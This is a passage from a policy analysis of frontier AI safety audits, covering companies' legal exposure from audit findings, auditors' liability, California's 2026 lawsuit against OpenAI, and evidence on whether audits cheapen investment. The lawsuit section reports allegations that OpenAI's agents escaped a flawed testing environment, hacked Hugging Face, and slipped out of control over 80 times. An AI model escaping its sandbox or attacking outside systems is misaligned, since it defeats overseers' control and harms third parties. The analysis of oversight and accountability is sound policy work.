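A presumption like Ohio's would give companies a strong reason to seek verification, and deployers might feel much safer. But a patient harmed by an ordinary careless mistake could find it nearly impossible to win a lawsuit. Every false pass would then both let a weak system into use and make it harder for the victims to recover their losses.

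### How an audit can become evidence against a company

An audit that finds a flaw can weaken a company's legal position. Judge Learned Hand suggested judging negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose an auditor tells a bank that a flaw in its payment agent has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million loss to customers, and that a fix would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $100,000, so the bank would have trouble defending a decision not to fix the flaw. Without the audit, it might have argued that it could not have known about the flaw.

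People who sue a company can often obtain reports that outside reviewers write about it. After a hacker stole data about more than 100 million Capital One customers and applicants in 2019, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report on the breach. Capital One argued that the report was confidential because its lawyers had needed it to prepare for lawsuits, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if it had not expected lawsuits.

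State governments are already using safety warnings against OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes Florida's attorney general saying the company "ignored internal and external safety warnings". If a court finds that a company knew of a danger, the company may also have to pay punitive damages, which many insurance policies do not cover.

A company that fears an audit report will be used against it in court might ask the auditor to examine less, report problems orally, or work through the company's lawyers so that the findings stay confidential. Each of these would make the audit less useful to deployers. Lawmakers could discourage this by protecting companies that promptly fix the problems an audit finds, while still letting victims use the report against companies that don't. Deployers also take on legal risk if they ignore a report's findings, because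 a hospital that reads a warning about a model and uses the model unchanged will find it harder to claim ignorance.

### What auditors owe to the people who rely on them

If an auditor carelessly passes a weak developer, a hospital that relied on the report may want to sue the auditor. Its ability to do so depends on the kind of harm and on whether the auditor knew the hospital would rely on the report.

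Courts have been reluctant to make auditors pay for the financial losses of everyone who reads their work. In 1931, New York's highest court ruled that an auditor was not liable for mere carelessness to a lender that had relied on the audited accounts of an insolvent rubber importer, though the auditor could be liable for fraud. Many states now use a wider rule, under which an auditor can be liable to a limited group of people it knows will use the report for a particular kind of decision. In Britain, the House of Lords ruled in 1990 that a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who used its published accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

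By analogy, a bank that reads the public summary of a frontier audit might have no claim if the auditor was careless. A bank that helped commission a pooled audit would be in a stronger position because it would have a contract with the auditor. Other deployers could ask the auditor to agree in writing that they may rely on the report, though the auditor would probably charge more or limit its liability.

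Courts have sometimes been more willing to allow lawsuits over careless endorsements that lead to physical injury. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A patient harmed by a certified medical AI system might make a similar argument against the certifier, but the result would depend on what the certificate promised and whether anyone had relied on it.

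Making auditors fully liable would give them a strong reason to be careful, but few could afford it. If 500 organisations relied on one $1 million audit and each lost $1 million because of a fault the auditor should have found, the claims would be 500 times the fee. A small nonprofit evaluator would go bankrupt long before paying them all, and its insurer would face the same problem of correlated losses as the developer's insurer. Fear of such claims could also drive away auditors when there are already too few. Capping liability at several times the fee, with no cap for fraud, would keep some of the incentive without exposing auditors to bankruptcy with every audit.

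### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which covers activities that interfere with the community's rights or safety. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

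The dispute is largely about what OpenAI knew and what it told people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the hack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure. It states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*.

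OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). That may not be enough, because the tugboat case shows that a risky practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it. OpenAI is also not the only target, since four days earlier four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving more than one developer's models.

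An earlier audit of OpenAI's testing environment could have affected the California case. If the auditor had found the weakness and OpenAI had fixed it, the hack might never have happened. If OpenAI had ignored the finding, California would have had a much stronger argument that the company knew of the danger. If a competent auditor had missed the weakness, OpenAI could have used the report to argue that the hack was hard to foresee.

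California is seeking civil penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. Any penalties would go to public authorities, so a business that lost money because of a fault in an OpenAI model would still have to bring its own claim, subject to the liability cap in its contract.

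## Whether audits make investment cheaper or larger

Brundage and colleagues expect safety audits to lower the cost of capital for frontier developers and to encourage investment in AI generally. The best evidence comes from audits of company accounts, which seem to make borrowing slightly cheaper for small firms. Frontier developers are in a very different position, because they are already raising record sums without company-wide safety audits.

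### Three kinds of investment

"Investment in AI" can mean money for frontier developers, money for companies that build products on their models, or what a hospital or bank spends on using AI. The table shows how much the people who provide each kind of investment could learn from an audit of the developer.

| Investment | What they do not know | What a developer audit could tell them |
|---|---|---|
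| Shares in a frontier developer, or loans to it | Whether revenue will cover the cost of computing power, whether rivals will catch up, and whether an accident or theft could ruin the company | How well the developer guards against accidents and theft |
| Capital for a company that builds on a frontier model | Whether customers want the product, and whether the developer will raise its prices, change the model or launch a competing product | How the developer tests and announces changes, and how secure the model is |
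| A deployer's own spending | Whether the system will work in its organisation and save money, and who will pay if it fails | Whether the model is secure, and whether it is the version the auditor examined |

Safety may be a small part of an investor's worries about a frontier developer. Suppose an investor thinks a developer has a 30 per cent chance of failing commercially and, independently, a 2 per cent chance of a ruinous accident. The total chance of losing the investment is about 31.4 per cent. If the investor lowered the estimated chance of an accident to 1 per cent after an audit, the total would fall to 30.7 per cent, which would hardly change what the investor was willing to pay.

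An audit could be more useful to a venture capital fund whose 20 start-ups all use the same model. One fault in the model could hurt all 20, and none of them could investigate the developer on its own. The fund would still have to judge each start-up's product and managers itself.

A deployer can often begin with a small trial and stop if it goes badly, so it needs less certainty at the start than a lender that commits money for ten years. An audit is more likely to affect a deployer's spending when the deployer moves from the trial to a use that could seriously hurt someone. Even then, other problems such as integration may hold the deployer back more, as the surveys of hospitals suggested.

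### Cheaper loans for audited firms

Most private companies in the United States can choose whether to have their accounts audited, so researchers can compare the interest rates paid by those that do and those that don't. *The Value of Auditor Assurance* (Blackwell, Noland and Winters, 1998) examined 212 revolving loan agreements, which let a company borrow and repay repeatedly up to a limit. Audited companies paid interest rates about a quarter of a percentage point lower, which would save $2,500 a year on a $1 million loan.

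Minnis (2011), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, found a larger difference across many more companies. Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, reports it as 69 basis points, which would save $6,900 a year on the same loan. The dissertation version, Minnis (2010), put it at 64 basis points, using about 26,000 sets of annual accounts. Roughly a quarter of those accounts had a full audit, and outside accountants had prepared or reviewed the rest.

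Minnis also found a plausible reason for the difference. Lenders want to know whether a company will have enough cash to repay them, and audited profits predicted the next year's cash flow better than unaudited profits did. Interest rates also followed the audited figures more closely, which suggests that lenders relied on them more. The benefit was greater for smaller companies, probably because their own accounting was weaker.

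Other studies have mixed findings on whether audits make loans cheaper. Cassar cites a survey of 1,481 US private companies that found no connection between audits and interest rates. A Korean study found that audited companies paid lower rates, and that rates fell when a company had its first audit. Lenders also have tax returns, credit scores and what a loan officer knows about the owner. Where these sources are good, an audit may add little new information.

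### The problem that better firms choose audits

Companies with audits might pay less interest even if audits had no effect on interest rates, because safer companies may be more likely to have them. Suppose lenders ignore audits and charge 6 per cent to the half of companies that are safe and 8 per cent to the half that are risky. If 80 per cent of the safe companies and 20 per cent of the risky ones have audits, companies with audits will pay 6.4 per cent on average and those without will pay 7.6 per cent, a difference of 120 basis points.

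Minnis tried to deal with this by using differences between US states in rules about accountants and business taxes, which may make companies in some states more likely to have an audit. If those rules affect interest rates only through audits, comparing states can help show how audits affect rates. Cassar reports that other researchers doubted this assumption, and adds that Minnis lacked data on loan terms and on the companies' owners, both of which affect interest rates.

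A different approach became possible in 2004, when Britain raised the size below which private companies could go without an audit. Some newly exempt companies kept their audits. Lenders had already seen these companies' audited accounts, but now they could also see that the companies had chosen to be audited.

Kausar, Shroff and White (2016), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, studied a change in the law that made audits voluntary. Once lenders could see which companies chose to be audited, those companies borrowed more, invested more and performed better. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of money. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, studied the same change. Credit ratings rose for companies that kept their audits, even though the amount of checking had not changed, and fell for companies that gave them up.

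These studies deal with the selection problem by measuring what lenders learn from a company's choice to be audited. They show that this choice can be a valuable signal, but not how much the auditor's work is worth. A signal works only if weak companies are less willing to send it. If any developer could pass a cheap and undemanding safety audit, investors would learn nothing from a developer's choice to have one.

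A legal requirement makes an audit a weaker signal that a company is careful, because careless companies must comply too. Minnis and Shroff (2017), in *Why Regulate Private Firm Disclosure and Auditing?*, list this among the drawbacks of compulsory audits. Once Illinois requires annual audits in 2028, having one will be little evidence that a large developer is careful. A developer could still stand out by choosing a more demanding audit than the law requires, or by publishing more of the report.

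### A certificate for quality management

ISO 9001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages quality, including how it keeps records and corrects mistakes. Independent certifiers check the organisation's procedures and do not test every product, so a certificate is closer to an audit of a whole developer than to a test of one model.

In a 2010 study of almost 1,000 companies in California, Levine and Toffel compared companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster.

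The study did not measure what the companies paid to borrow, and matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the matched companies. A company might seek certification because a large customer has promised it a contract, in which case the contract could explain much of its growth. Brundage and colleagues hope that safety audits will help developers win contracts in the same way, and the study is consistent with that. But although adopters grew much faster, their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of their injuries did not fall.

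### Record sums without a safety audit

Frontier developers have had little trouble raising money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. It went public in November, selling a final total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale at the same time brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

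Anthropic is not the only developer to have done this. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, though it also launches rockets and sells internet access. OpenAI has been seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion.

These companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, but investors already had an external review to draw on. Anthropic had let METR review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits, though it covered only one kind of risk.

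A bank that lends to a small builder may not know whether last year's profits were real, whereas investors in Anthropic had audited accounts, a long securities filing and many analysts' opinions. A safety audit would give those investors a different kind of information, but nobody has yet worked out how to turn a finding about a model's behaviour into a forecast of a developer's cash flow. The research on loans may apply better to small companies that build on frontier models, because their lenders also lack basic facts.

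But even a tiny reduction in interest rates could pay for an audit. A developer that borrowed $10 billion would recover the cost of a $1 million audit within a year if its interest rate fell by one basis point. No study could detect such a small change among a handful of developers, so the lack of visible savings does not prove that there are none.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

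Anthropic's October filing warns investors about safety at length. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section has 69,800 words, more than four times as many as the one in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

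Anthropic's S-1 filing warns that the company's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It says AI systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention", and that a serious incident could involve any company's frontier AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

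These warnings describe what could go wrong, but not how likely it is or how well Anthropic's safeguards work. A long list of dangers also helps a company defend itself if shareholders later sue. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing still plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most difficulties in controlling AI as ordinary problems.

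US law requires an independent audit of the accounts in such a filing, but not of its statements about safety. A safety auditor could check, for example, whether Anthropic finished its planned safety measures before releasing its last three models. Investors would learn much more from that than from a general warning that safety might fall behind.

Investors might still pay too little attention to an audit's findings, since they can lose no more than they invested. If an accident destroyed a company worth $1.5 trillion and did $5 trillion of damage to other people, the shareholders would bear less than a quarter of the total loss. A company that investors consider safe may therefore be far too dangerous for the public. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

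### Whether any investor has asked for an audit

There seems to be no public case of an investor or lender making a safety audit a condition of funding a frontier developer. Private contracts could include such a condition, and some investors may have made their own enquiries. The closest public examples are shareholder proposals. In 2024, for example, some Alphabet shareholders proposed an independent assessment of how the company's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. The proposal was not about the safety of frontier models, and it failed.

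Investors know about the risk. In Lauricella's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook discusses AI models "going rogue" as one of Anthropic's challenges. Investors who don't ask for audits may trust the developer, doubt that auditors would find anything, or fear that another investor will offer the money without conditions.

The 2008 housing crash gives some reason not to treat their silence as proof that audits are useless. *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification* (Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland, 2017) examined what American banks asked of construction companies before and after the crash. During the boom, banks cut back on collecting audited accounts from these companies at nearly twice the rate they did in other industries. Banks that had relied less on audited accounts during the boom had larger loan losses in the crash, and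 construction companies without audits were less likely to survive.

Careless banks may also have made bad loans for other reasons, so the missing audits did not necessarily cause the losses. But the study shows that lenders can stop asking for evidence when an industry is growing quickly, which may be when they most need it. Investors in frontier AI could be making the same mistake.

Lenders can also find substitutes for audits. *Financial Statements not Required*, by Sutherland, Minnis and Vetter, reports a "stark decline" in how often American banks collected verified financial statements from smaller businesses. If investors come to rely on public tests, incident reports or insurers' judgments about AI, safety audits may never become a standard condition of funding.

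### Three Mile Island and shocks to a whole industry

Audits might matter more to investors as protection against an accident that damages the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues cite Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, but give no figures for the accident's effect on investment.

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, fewer than five a year from 1975 to 1978, and none for nearly three decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hultman and Koomey argued in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013) that the decline had begun before the accident. Construction costs had risen sharply, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

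The Three Mile Island accident still hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Hill and Schneeweis found in 1983 that it reduced the share prices of utilities with nuclear plants more than those of other utilities. Regulators also demanded changes to reactors still under construction, which delayed them and made them more expensive. The accident is therefore good evidence that one company's accident can make investment more expensive for its competitors, but poor evidence that a single accident can end investment in an industry that is otherwise doing well.

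In December 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect plants and share their detailed findings with the operators in confidence. The industry's insurer has used the results in setting premiums. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, though changes in ownership and in electricity markets probably helped. Even so, utilities did not start ordering new reactors again until 2008. The inspections may have protected existing investment in nuclear power without attracting more.

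Frontier AI has already had a mild test of how investors react to an incident. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic still sold its shares above the proposed price range that November. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, but many things other than the hack could explain the difference. An accident that killed people might frighten investors much more.

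If a disaster happened, careful developers could use their audits to show that they were different from the company responsible. But if that company had also passed an audit, investors might stop trusting any of the audits.

The possibility of an industry-wide shock also helps explain why investors may demand too little safety. Suppose there are five developers, each worth $1 trillion, and a serious accident at any of them would cut the value of all five by 20 per cent. An auditor finds a flaw in one developer's next model. Delaying the release to fix it would cost that developer $5 billion and reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point.

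The delay would be worth $2 billion to the developer's own shareholders (1 per cent of $200 billion), so they would lose $3 billion overall. But it would be worth $10 billion to the shareholders of all five developers together, twice what it costs. An investment fund with equal stakes in all five should therefore want the delay, while someone who owned shares in only one might oppose it. The calculation leaves out the benefit to people who own no shares.

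The case for compulsory audits is stronger for AI safety than for the accounts of small private companies, because much of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster would go to people outside the audited company. When Minnis and Shroff surveyed more than 2,000 European companies, most wanted governments to stop requiring audits of their accounts. The companies seemed to think that the benefits, such as cheaper loans, went mainly to the audited company, which could decide for itself whether to pay for an audit.

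### Whether audits favour large developers

Compulsory audits could also reduce competition, because part of an audit's cost is the same for every company. A $1 million audit is trivial for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, but it would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. Large developers also have staff to answer evaluators' questions, and they already know the leading evaluators.

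Evidence from financial audits supports this concern. Chicago Booth Review's *The Benefits, and Limits, of Financial-Reporting Regulation* (2018) describes research by Matthias Breuer on 26 European countries, where private companies above a certain size must have audits. Breuer found that these requirements deterred companies, especially small ones, from starting up, and he found no offsetting industry-wide benefits. But he studied how efficiently industries use money and labour, and a safety audit is meant to prevent a different kind of harm.

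New rules for large companies can also make audits more expensive for everyone else. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*, the stricter rules for listed companies after Enron's collapse raised audit prices for private companies and nonprofits. Qualified AI auditors are already scarce, so if the six companies that signed the White House accord all hire one by the end of December, smaller developers may have to wait or pay more.

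For companies that train frontier models from scratch, though, the cost of audits is a minor obstacle compared with the cost of computing power. Mowshowitz estimates from the filing that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Even $8 million a year for audits would be only 0.001 per cent of that. A start-up that couldn't afford the audit would have far too little money to compete with Anthropic at training models.

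The cost of an audit would matter more to small developers that extend someone else's model. Companies that only build ordinary products on a frontier model would not need a frontier audit themselves, and might benefit from one the model's developer paid for.

The usual answer is to ask less of companies that pose less risk, for example by requiring a lower assurance level. Some evidence suggests that lighter rules for small companies can work. In 2020, US regulators exempted more listed companies with low revenue from audits of their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024) found in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* that the exemption did not significantly reduce the quality of the companies' financial reports.

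Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI developer is. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion without having released a product. If a law applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, such a company could train a very dangerous model without ever needing an audit. A better rule would depend on what a developer's models can do. Regulators could use a cheap screening test to decide which small developers need a full audit, and public money could help pay for those audits.

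The scope of the rules also matters because large developers will try to influence it. Minnis and Shroff cite research showing that established companies tend to support regulation that protects their position. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could favour those companies' procedures, which would be expensive for a newcomer to copy. Giving smaller developers and deployers a say in the standards would make such favouritism harder.
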